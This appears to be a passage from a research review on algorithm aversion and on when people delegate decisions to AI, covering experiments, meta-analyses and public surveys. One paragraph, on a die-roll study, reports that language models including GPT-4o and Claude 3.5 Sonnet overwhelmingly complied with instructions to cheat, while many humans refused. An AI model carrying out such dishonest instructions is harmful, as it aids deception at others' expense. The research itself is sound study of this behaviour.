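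Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2022), participants used a robo-adviser in only about 40% of cases, although it always made the choice with the highest expected payment. But the presentation *Trust in interactions with AI systems* outlines an experiment in which people choosing between lotteries mostly delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to follow the preferences suggested by their earlier choices. Users of this second algorithm were more likely to abandon it after a round in which they won nothing, but users of the first were not.

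If people mainly wanted to keep control, most of them should have refused both algorithms. They may be more willing to give up control when the algorithm pursues a simple goal they already share, because they know in advance what it will do and why. The result also fits poorly with uniqueness neglect, since the less popular algorithm was the one that adapted to the individual.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults with experience of AI, found that respondents often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say. They favoured more automation if they expected the agent to save them money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. Experiments with real payoffs rarely offer this kind of partial delegation. When the only options are full delegation or none, people who want to stay involved will appear to refuse,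 although they would have delegated most of the task.

The wish to decide for oneself can explain why a manager prefers to pick job candidates personally, but not why a defendant prefers a human judge or a patient prefers a human surgeon, since the defendant and the patient don't make the decision either way. It also can't explain why 57% of participants chose human advisers over an equally good neural network.

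### A donation to one of two charities

Moral decisions produced the largest aversion in the scenario experiments, so a real moral choice is a demanding test. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two such experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with a total of 5,639 participants. Participants could send $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to Helen Keller International, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. If they did nothing for 20 seconds, the money went to the malaria charity. The task borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to step in to save several people at the expense of one. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

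Each participant could make the choice themselves or delegate it. Half could delegate to an AI, about which they were told nothing, and the other half to a randomly drawn participant, whose own choice would then count. Participants who delegated would never learn where the money went. The first experiment had 800 participants, mainly students. The second had about 4,800 adults from samples that matched the German and American populations on age and gender, and included a version in which the decision was hypothetical.

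| Experiment | Delegated to the AI | Delegated to another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In every row, participants delegated more often when the delegate was an AI. This difference did not vary significantly between the two countries, or by age or gender. Most people still decided for themselves even when an AI was available, so the wish for control appeared here too.

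The second experiment is an unusually clean test of whether hypothetical answers match real choices, because both versions used the same charities and the same delegates. Making the decision real raised delegation to the AI by about 4 percentage points and lowered delegation to a person by about 5, so hypothetical answers slightly understated people's willingness to use the AI. Because the hypothetical answers also favoured the AI, the use of hypothetical questions cannot fully explain why people strongly preferred a human in Bigman and Gray's life-and-death scenarios.

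Hüholt and Szech argue that the AI helped participants escape responsibility. People who delegated reported feeling and wanting less responsibility, on average 0.76 points less on a 5-point scale, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Those who found the decision very difficult delegated more often than those who found it very easy (41% compared with 17% in the second experiment). These are correlations, so people who never felt responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

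The evidence on beliefs is stronger because it compares randomly assigned groups. All participants in the second experiment, including those who could delegate only to a person, rated how well an AI can make such decisions. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both versions. Since a real donation should not make an AI more competent, Hüholt and Szech infer that participants raised their opinion of the AI when doing so helped them justify avoiding the decision.

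The effect is small (d = 0.17), and other explanations are possible. A real decision might make people think harder about what the AI could do. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have wanted to defend their choice. All the average ratings were below the middle of the scale, so participants did not have to think highly of the AI to let it make a decision about children's health when the alternative was to decide themselves or leave it to a stranger.

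The researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. The two delegates' decisions therefore reflected much the same human judgement, but nobody choosing between them knew this.

### Delegating a chance to cheat

An AI delegate can also spare people the discomfort of acting dishonestly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which participants privately watched ten die rolls and earned as many cents as they reported, from 1 for a one to 6 for a six. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and they differed in how they gave it instructions:

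- With explicit rules, participants stated what the machine should report for each roll. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- With training data, participants picked an example dataset, which could be honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest. About 50% picked the honest one.
- With a goal, participants set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

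Ninety-five percent of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. People cheated more often when their instructions were vaguer, presumably because they did not have to spell out the lie.

A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, whichever method they had for instructing the machine. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions gave them better cover for cheating. That cover did change what people asked the machine to do.

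In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine agent. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Later models may refuse more often. The most effective remedy tested was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the user's instructions, but it is hard to write such a ban in advance for every task.

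Delegation can also make people more considerate. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and they behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents. Setting a policy in advance for a group problem may make people think more about the common interest, and less about their own, than setting a dial marked "profit" does.

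### Letting ChatGPT play for you

Many everyday decisions affect another person who will react to them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, paired 2,905 people online to play five standard economic games for money, which involved dividing a sum, trusting a partner, cooperating and coordinating. One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support, and in some versions that player could let ChatGPT decide.

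Players delegated 38% of the time when their partner could respond to the use of AI, and 41% when the partner could not tell. The small gap may reflect a justified fear of the partner's reaction. When partners knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decision, 62% trusted it with money, compared with 74% who trusted a human. They also cooperated less and made lower offers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), put the resulting loss in expected payoffs at 6%. When partners did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate.

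So people in the same population were fairly willing to use the AI but fairly unwilling to deal with it as partners. The partners' reactions resemble the aversion in the scenario experiments, where most participants imagined being subject to a machine's decision or observing one.

The experiment also tested personalisation. Some players first answered seven either-or questions, such as whether they valued fairness or efficiency more, and knew that ChatGPT would take their answers into account. They delegated 39% of the time, compared with 40% for players without this option. Seven questions may be too few to make anyone feel understood, and the players who answered them did not think the AI represented people adequately. Still, the result does not support the idea that people delegate less because an AI ignores their individuality. The experiment had no human delegate, so it cannot show whether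 players would have been as willing to let another person play for them.

### Why people delegate moral choices they would deny to machines

A difference in role could explain much of the gap between the donation experiments and the moral scenarios. Bigman and Gray's participants mostly judged who should decide and had no decision of their own to avoid, whereas participants in the Karlsruhe donation experiments faced the choice themselves. A study by Freisinger and Schneider, described by Hüholt and Szech, varied participants' roles within one fictional case about layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than those deciding for someone else. People affected by the decision preferred a human, at least when the decider was acting on their own behalf.

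Role cannot be the whole explanation, because Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people were reluctant to delegate a moral decision to a machine even when the choice was theirs. Attitudes may have shifted since then. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people who have used chatbots may now trust an AI to make a sound moral choice more than they would trust an average person. In their first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would make a better decision, but only 4% of those who delegated to a person said this of that person.

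That comparison also shows how much the appeal of an AI depends on the human alternative. In Bigman and Gray's studies, the human was often a trained expert, whereas the Karlsruhe donors' only human alternative was a stranger who knew no more than they did. Donors might find an AI much less attractive if the alternative were someone who evaluates charities for a living.

The small stakes are another possible explanation. Few people would compare a $7 donation with an operation on a child, even though both charities prevent deaths. Within the donation experiments, though, higher stakes did not make people less willing to delegate to the AI. More of them delegated when the money was real, and making participants choose which donation to destroy made no significant difference. The range of stakes is far too narrow to show what people would do when a life is at stake.

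Several lines of evidence support the idea that people delegate to relieve themselves of responsibility. Participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) chose whether their own performance on logic puzzles or a delegate's would set a third person's pay. The delegate was either a human or a machine programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. According to Hüholt and Szech, the research showed that observers punish a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if the decision-maker delegated to a machine rather than a person. However, Gogoll and Uhl found that observers reward people less if they delegate to a machine. A decision-maker who expects a bad outcome therefore has more reason to use a machine than one who hopes for praise.

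Participants' own explanations fit the theory less well. Only 19% of those who delegated the donation to the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. People may not admit this motive, or may not notice it if they have persuaded themselves that the AI is the better judge. But this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because both mentioning the motive and not mentioning it would count as support. The optional die-roll study also fits poorly, because participants did not delegate more often when the instructions made it easier to deny responsibility.

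If people use an AI to avoid a painful decision, they may also avoid learning how it decided. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants. Participants saw an AI's decision in a moral dilemma or a neutral case and chose whether to read an explanation. Most read it. Those more concerned with defending their existing views read it less often, and they avoided it most when the AI had disagreed with them, which is when a reviewer would have the most reason to read it.

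## What the meta-analyses find across domains

The experiments described so far differ in many ways, so comparing two of them rarely shows why people accepted an algorithm in one and refused it in the other. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale, such as d, and averages them, giving more weight to more precise results. Researchers can then compare groups of studies, such as medical and financial ones, to see which features go with stronger aversion.

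Three meta-analyses from 2025 cover a wide range of tasks: *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues), *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela), and *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang).

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Effect sizes | Participants | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 163 | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 or −0.50, depending on the task |
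| Zehnle and colleagues | 172 | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 136 | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

Qin and colleagues included many of the experiments already described, among them the 2015 forecasting studies, Logg's experiments on advice, Longoni's on medicine, and Bigman and Gray's on moral decisions. Their averages therefore summarise that evidence and can't independently confirm it.

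The overall average effects are small. At a d of −0.21, a randomly chosen participant who judged an AI would respond more favourably than one who judged a human about 44% of the time. But the effects vary so much around that average that it is a poor guide to any particular decision. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve with the spread Zehnle and colleagues estimate, about a third favour the AI.

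### Capability and personal treatment

In their Capability–Personalization Framework, Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer an AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. Coders rated the task in each study on both points. The pooled effect was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held, and −0.50, in favour of humans, when either failed.

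The grid below gives the average d for each combination after the researchers removed eight outliers. Most of the example tasks come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, an article about the research.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 (forecasting sales, dating a painting) | −0.43 (diagnosing skin cancer, recommending films) |
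| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 (running an experiment with human participants) | −0.36 (sentencing an offender) |

The John Smith experiments suggest where sentencing belongs, because participants expected the algorithm to be less accurate than a judge and to understand John less well. Financial tasks and moral decisions each fall into more than one cell. Forecasting share prices belongs with forecasting sales, but fitting a client's savings to their retirement plans calls for personal treatment. Among moral decisions, parole depends on the individual prisoner, but a drone strike needs no personal treatment, so people's objection to a machine ordering one would have to come from doubts about the machine's ability.

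Tasks that fail both conditions do not meet more aversion than tasks that fail one. When the researchers instead divided the tasks at the median ratings, aversion was strongest (−0.70) where AI seemed less capable and personal treatment unnecessary. The framework predicts only whether people will prefer AI or a human for a task, so this result doesn't refute it, but it cannot rank the tasks people refuse to delegate by how strong their aversion is.

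Several cases fit the framework badly. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants consider it very personal. The same task then belongs in two cells, and a single rating by coders hides the difference. Medical choices with stated success rates are harder to fit. In a case about surgery on a child, which is highly personal, most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose a computer over a doctor when the computer's success rate was much higher. Participants in the 2019 medical experiments also preferred a more accurate computer to a less accurate doctor. A large enough advantage in accuracy can apparently make up for the lack of personal treatment, but the framework treats each condition as either met or unmet.

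In the Karlsruhe donation experiments, participants delegated to the AI more often than to a stranger, even though they had a fairly low opinion of its ability. Whether people see an AI as "more capable than humans" depends on which humans they have in mind.

Qin and colleagues also divided the tasks in other ways, using ratings of how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each involved. None of these divisions produced a group of tasks where people clearly preferred AI. Among tasks where AI seemed capable, people responded about as well to it in emotional tasks (0.18) as in unemotional ones (0.07). Zehnle and colleagues likewise found little difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26), so objectivity seems to predict little across very different tasks. Castelo and colleagues had found that describing a task as objective increased reliance on an algorithm,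 but they were comparing descriptions of the same task.

### Domains and types of AI

Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effect sizes by domain:

| Domain | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 7 | −0.80 |
| Legal matters and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 |
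| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |

In *Not all AI is created equal*, an Esade article about the research, Valenzuela describes the first three as high-stakes domains. But the stakes in healthcare are about as high, and aversion there was almost the same as for entertainment. The figure for transport is based on so few results that it could easily change.

Aversion averaged −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. It averaged −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. The second comparison supports one explanation for the Karlsruhe results, where the only human alternative was a stranger.

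Accuracy mattered too. The average effect size was −0.53 for AI that performed worse than the human, −0.23 for AI that performed equally well and −0.11 for AI that performed better. The last figure, which bears on aversion in the strict sense, comes from only 35 of the 440 effect sizes and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For 275 of the 440, the researchers could not code how the AI's performance compared with the human's. Most of this literature therefore measures aversion in the loose sense, and its averages do not show that people generally reject an algorithm they know to be better.

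People were less averse to AI that recognised their uniqueness (−0.13) than to AI that did not (−0.24). The difference is in the direction uniqueness neglect predicts, but it could be due to chance, so the data do not establish Valenzuela's claim in the Esade article that any such AI will get a better response.

### Change over time

Aversion has weakened. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those published from 2020 onwards. The average for people's judgements of what AI can do rose from −0.31 to 0.02, so recent participants on average rated AI about as competent as humans. Their feelings about AI improved even more, from −0.60 to −0.17, but remained somewhat negative, as did their behavioural responses (−0.19).

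Researchers may have changed what they study over the same period, for example by testing better systems or comparing them with less expert humans. Li and colleagues partly checked for this by adjusting the trend for 21 other features of the studies, and acceptance still rose by 0.02 a year, or about 0.2 over a decade. Their analysis provides little evidence about the effect of chatbots, because it includes no studies published after 2023 and groups together all those from 2020 onwards. The Esade article nonetheless says that resistance fell especially after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

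Newer meta-analyses, all about customers, still find aversion. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 468 effect sizes and found that customers still respond less favourably to AI on average. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) compared customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms with their responses to human staff. It found that the disadvantage of automation was smaller than researchers had assumed and appeared mainly in customers' feelings and perceptions.

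### Advice, action and the person who must act

Li and colleagues propose that people may judge AI as a tool, by its usefulness and cost, or as an agent, by whether they would let it act for them. The difference between advice and delegation concerns AI as an agent. They coded an AI as advisory if it made recommendations that people could ignore, and as performative if it carried out decisions with little or no human intervention. With other features held constant, acceptance was lower for performative AI by d = 0.34. This means that a random person offered an advisory system would be more accepting than one offered a performative system about 59% of the time.

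Acceptance was also 0.20 lower for tasks with a moral element and 0.23 lower for those involving sensitive personal data. It was 0.48 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, although only 21 effect sizes came from such cases. User involvement in the process made no clear difference, whereas people in the forecasting experiments accepted a model much more readily if they could adjust its output. But Li and colleagues defined involvement broadly, from supplying data to adjusting the system by hand, so their result does not isolate the effect of adjusting the output.

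Jin, Yang and colleagues, in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, separated studies by what participants had to do with the advice. Participants who had to decide whether to follow a recommendation generally preferred it to come from a human, while those who only evaluated its content showed no significant preference. For example, people rate a health plan from an AI as highly as one from a human but are more likely to adopt the human's, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*.

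This helps explain why patients can rate a chatbot's answers above a doctor's and still want a doctor to treat them. It does not explain why bystanders in the moral scenarios strongly preferred humans, but those bystanders were judging who should have the power to decide rather than the quality of advice.

### Remedies for aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tested ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average the remedies worked, with an effect of 0.23. The researchers grouped the remedies by whether they addressed the person, the algorithm or the context, meaning the environment in which people use the algorithm. Changes to the context worked best, with an effect of 0.55 on a measure similar to d. Telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective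 terms were among the most promising approaches.

Remedies may not cancel aversion out, even though their average effect is about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. Researchers test remedies where they expect people to resist, so the initial level of aversion probably differs. Neither of the two approaches just mentioned gives people evidence that the algorithm is accurate, so both could increase the use of a bad algorithm as much as that of a good one.

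### Why the results disagree

The meta-analyses differ on whether people are more averse to algorithms in what they do than in what they say. Qin and colleagues found that, in tasks where people preferred AI, the preference was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.27 lower for behavioural measures. Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in behaviour (an average of −0.14) than in other measures (−0.23), though the difference could be due to chance.

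Much of this depends on what counts as behaviour. Li and colleagues included intentions to use AI, so more than half of their effect sizes were behavioural, although only 7 of the 287 came from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues defined behaviour more narrowly, and it accounted for 15% of their effect sizes. The statistical model also matters. Without adjusting for anything else, Li and colleagues found averages of −0.17 for behaviour and −0.12 for attitudes, which did not differ significantly.

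The meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that, in tasks where people already preferred AI, the preference was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant robots as an example. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots (−0.83, compared with −0.24 for algorithms), though the robot figure is based on 13 effect sizes. Both findings could be right if people welcome robots that carry plates but dislike robots that do more delicate work.

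The meta-analyses also selected studies differently. Li and colleagues accepted only published work from journals and conferences in the upper half of their fields. Qin and colleagues also included unpublished papers, as well as studies of news articles written by computers and small talk with robots. About 60% of the effect sizes that Zehnle and colleagues collected came from information systems and marketing, and only 1% came from law.

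Study design accounts for part of the measured aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found it was twice as strong when the same participants judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when separate groups did (−0.19). They also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but their results for individual features of realism only weakly support this. Aversion was slightly weaker in studies with real incentives (−0.16, against −0.22) and slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25, against −0.21), and either difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found acceptance 0.36 higher when participants could earn something extra.

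Finally, Qin and colleagues did not have ratings from the original participants, so their coders judged how capable AI would seem in each task. A coder who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may rate it as less capable for that reason, which would make the framework look more successful than it is.

### Stakes and reversibility

None of the three broad meta-analyses coded whether people can undo a mistake. Zehnle and colleagues coded how consequential each task was, and found average aversion of −0.28 for highly consequential tasks and −0.17 for others. The 0.11 gap could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap of about 0.25. Li and colleagues found no clear effect of whether the outcome affected people other than the user, but this measures who bears the consequences, not how large they are. Qin and colleagues tested neither the size of the consequences nor who bears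 them.

Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, examined risk more closely, using 1,191 effect sizes from research on customer service. They found that its influence depends on the kind of risk:

- Functional risk is the chance that the service falls short of expectations, as financial advice may. Customers saw automated agents as less competent than humans, but the gap was smaller for tasks with this risk (−0.06) than for those without it (−0.17).
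- Psychological risk is the chance of embarrassment or hurt self-esteem, for example in private tutoring. Here the gap in perceived competence disappeared, perhaps because a machine does not judge the customer.
- Social risk is the chance of losing face in front of bystanders. It widened the gap from −0.14 to −0.42.

These figures are standardised coefficients, so they are not directly comparable with d. They also describe how competent an agent seems, and a customer may think a system is competent but still not let it decide. None of the three kinds of risk measures how much a person could lose, since a disappointing film recommendation and a failed investment could both count as functional risks.

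### Publication bias and older algorithms

Averages can mislead if studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Here the bias could run in either direction, since a surprising rejection of algorithms and a surprising preference for them both make a good paper. Tests by Qin and colleagues gave mixed results. When personal treatment seemed necessary, published studies found more aversion than unpublished ones for tasks where AI seemed less capable (by 0.83), but less aversion where AI seemed more capable (by 0.82). Li and colleagues found little sign of bias, but they had no unpublished studies for comparison.

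The age of the algorithms is a more serious limitation. The articles that Qin and colleagues included appeared between 2000 and 2022. Participants in the earliest studies were thinking of systems such as an aid for spotting targets in photographs, and almost no participants in any of the studies could have had a modern chatbot in mind. If the framework is right, its two conditions may still hold as tasks move between cells. As people come to see AI as more capable at forecasting, diagnosis or legal research, aversion should fade first where people don't expect personal treatment. It should last longer in medicine and the courts, unless people also start to feel that a chatbot that remembers their circumstances treats them as individuals.

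## Surveys of what the public would let AI decide

Many respondents to surveys from 2025 and 2026 have used a modern chatbot, and the largest surveys use samples chosen to represent all US adults. A survey can also compare many tasks, while most experiments cover only a few. But respondents say only what they would accept. They are also seldom told how accurate the AI is, so any reluctance they express is aversion in the loose sense.

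### Health tasks with and without human review

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults about AI in healthcare (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). For each of eight tasks, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it only with a final review by a human, or reject it. They were most open to AI translating for a patient. 26% would let it translate alone, 52% wanted a human to review the result, and 12% rejected it. They were least open to AI deciding health insurance claims, with 5% willing to let it decide alone and 46% rejecting it.

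About half or more accepted AI analysing or explaining medical scans and laboratory tests if a human reviewed its work, but support for letting AI make diagnoses on its own was weak. These results depend heavily on Pew's including human review as an option. If the only answers had been yes and no, the 52% who wanted a reviewed translation would have had to choose one, and measured support could have been anywhere from 26% to 78%.

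Yam and colleagues relate the pattern to the stakes of each task. Insurance claims also differ from translation in that an insurer saves money when it rejects a claim, so people may distrust the insurer as much as its software. Without a matching question about claims decided by an insurance employee, the answers cannot separate distrust of the insurer from distrust of the software.

People with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI for all eight tasks. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to it, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Responses also differed by race and ethnicity. For insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults accepted some role for AI, while between 39% and 45% of White, Hispanic and Black adults did.

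In the same survey, Pew asked whether a healthcare provider should tell patients about its use of AI. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, give these results:

| Use of AI | Should tell patients | Need not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
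| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |

Many of the people who want to be told that AI analysed their scan would still accept the analysis. But doctors who disclose that they use AI may lose some trust. In the experiment by Chen and Cui described earlier, patients trusted a doctor less when the description mentioned that the doctor used AI.

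According to Pew Research Center's *White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say*, the rise from scheduling to diagnosis appears in every ethnic group, but it is larger among White adults (57% to 86%) than among Black adults (46% to 64%) or Hispanic adults (60% to 72%).

Many patients have no way of acting on these preferences. Only 16% of respondents said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Just over half (53%) felt they had little or no say in this, and 63% wanted more. These patients are subject to a decision that someone else has delegated, because the hospital chooses the system and they may never hear of it.

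In June 2026, 37% of Americans expected AI in healthcare to improve patients' health, and 36% expected it to make their health worse. Overall views had changed little since 2022, but younger and older adults had moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 percentage points to 42%.

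### Crime, courts and private life

Outside healthcare, Pew's September 2025 report on AI's role in society found more support for using AI to forecast the weather and detect crime than for using it in matchmaking or religion. O'Brien notes in *Americans want AI to stay out of their personal lives* that half of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI.

This ordering may reflect how easily people can check the answers. They can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, and an investigator can check a suspicious payment, but nobody can mark advice about faith as right or wrong. This fits the finding by Castelo and colleagues that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Possible harm does not explain the ordering, since a false accusation usually does more damage than a bad date. Respondents may also have pictured different amounts of delegation. A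 system that detects crime may only flag a case for the police, whereas nobody else reviews the answer when a person asks a chatbot about God.

People who support using AI to detect crime may not support using it in the courtroom. Lubars and Tan's 2019 survey covered 100 tasks, including legal and personal decisions. Respondents chose a level of AI involvement from 1 (a person does everything) to 4 (AI does everything). Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it.

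| Task | Who would otherwise do it | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a business meeting | Respondent | 3.0 |
| Diagnosing flu | Someone else | 2.4 |
| Deciding whom to hire | Someone else | 2.2 |
| Diagnosing cancer | Someone else | 2.0 |
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | Someone else | 1.8 |
| Deciding whom to hire | Respondent | 1.8 |
| Reading bedtime stories to one's child | Respondent | 1.8 |
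| Deciding guilt as a juror | Respondent | 1.4 |
| Explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment options | Someone else | 1.4 |

Each average comes from about five people, so one person answering one step higher or lower would shift it by 0.2. The exact order therefore means little, but the large gap between scheduling a meeting and serving on a jury is probably real, and it is consistent with the scenario experiments on robot judges.

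Lubars and Tan designed the survey around four factors that might govern delegation: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with how much AI involvement respondents chose, at 0.52 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined someone else doing it. Respondents wanted less AI in tasks that required social skills (correlations of −0.30 and −0.29) or creativity (−0.22 and −0.29). Whether they needed to understand the AI's reasons made no clear difference.

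Motivation had no reliable effect across all the tasks, but it may explain individual cases. Reading bedtime stories carries little risk, and people trusted AI to do it nearly as much as they trusted it to schedule a meeting. They still wanted to read the stories themselves, presumably because they enjoy it. People also disagreed a good deal about which tasks they would do themselves, especially cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

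Of Pew's eight health tasks, only deciding insurance claims closely resembles deciding welfare benefits. Both determine whether a person is entitled to money, which the person often badly needs. The resistance to AI in insurance claims is consistent with the fairly strong aversion (−0.40) that Zehnle and colleagues found in studies of social welfare. However, people usually cannot choose another benefits office, and benefits offices and insurers have different reasons for turning people down.

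All these surveys cover Americans. The closest international comparison is the six-country study by Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, in which strong majorities in every country preferred a human to an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. Its scenarios mostly involved serious risks, so it doesn't show whether people elsewhere would be as willing as Americans to let AI handle translation or weather forecasts.

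### Everyday tasks from travel to mental health

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, published in November 2026, provides the most detailed comparison of ordinary tasks. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They read that an AI agent is a program that can interpret information, make decisions and act to achieve a user's goals. For each task, they imagined an AI that could do all of it and rated how much they would hand over, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

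| Area | Examples of tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights, tracking lost baggage | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages, translation | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language, coding | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes, monitoring home safety | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Budgeting, cancelling subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants, preparing expenses | 1.96 |
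| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms, tracking medicines | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing, video editing | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Coping with stress, journaling | 1.51 |

Answers vary more between respondents than between areas. Even for mental health, the average lies between "a little" and "a moderate amount", and 10% of respondents would let AI do the entire task. Averages can also hide disagreement. In personal finance, 17.0% wanted AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing.

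Respondents chose full automation in only 15% of cases, even though the AI in the question was fully capable. They probably did not fully accept that premise, because trust in the AI to complete the task was by far the strongest predictor of how much they would hand over. Doubts about the AI's ability may therefore explain some of the other 85%.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each attitude was related to willingness, holding the others constant. Each additional point of trust, on a 5-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation. Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more. Each point of expected savings was associated with 0.07 points more, and each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. The difference between the lowest and highest answers amounts to about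 0.3 points of automation for either savings or worry, and 1.9 points for trust.

Trust also helps explain the ranking. On average, respondents trusted AI 0.83 points more with travel than with mental health. Multiplying this by 0.47 gives 0.39, a little under half of the 0.89-point gap in willingness between the two areas. This calculation assumes that trust causes willingness, but people who already want to hand over a task may persuade themselves that the AI is reliable, as some participants in the Karlsruhe donation experiments seem to have done. The effect of earlier use is equally ambiguous, because people who like the idea of an AI travel agent are more likely to have tried one.

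Privacy concerns were strongest in mental health and personal finance but had no separate effect. A task's consequences for the long-term well-being of the respondent and of other people also had estimated effects close to zero.

Respondents trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) and a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about equally, and an AI alone less (3.02). For many of these tasks, though, people's realistic alternative to AI may be to do the work themselves, since few would employ someone to write a packing list, for example.

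### AI execution with human approval

Respondents who would give AI at least a little of a task described in their own words how it should do the work. In about two-thirds of the 2,156 usable answers, they wanted the AI to help, suggest or work alongside the person, and in 48% they wanted it to carry out the task or produce the finished result. About a quarter of answers included both. For appointment scheduling, 77% wanted the AI to carry out the task, while for support during emotional distress, 92% wanted help or guidance.

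Some respondents set out a clear division of labour. One wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. Another wanted an agent to cancel subscriptions and then prove it had done so. The researchers call this "bounded autonomy".

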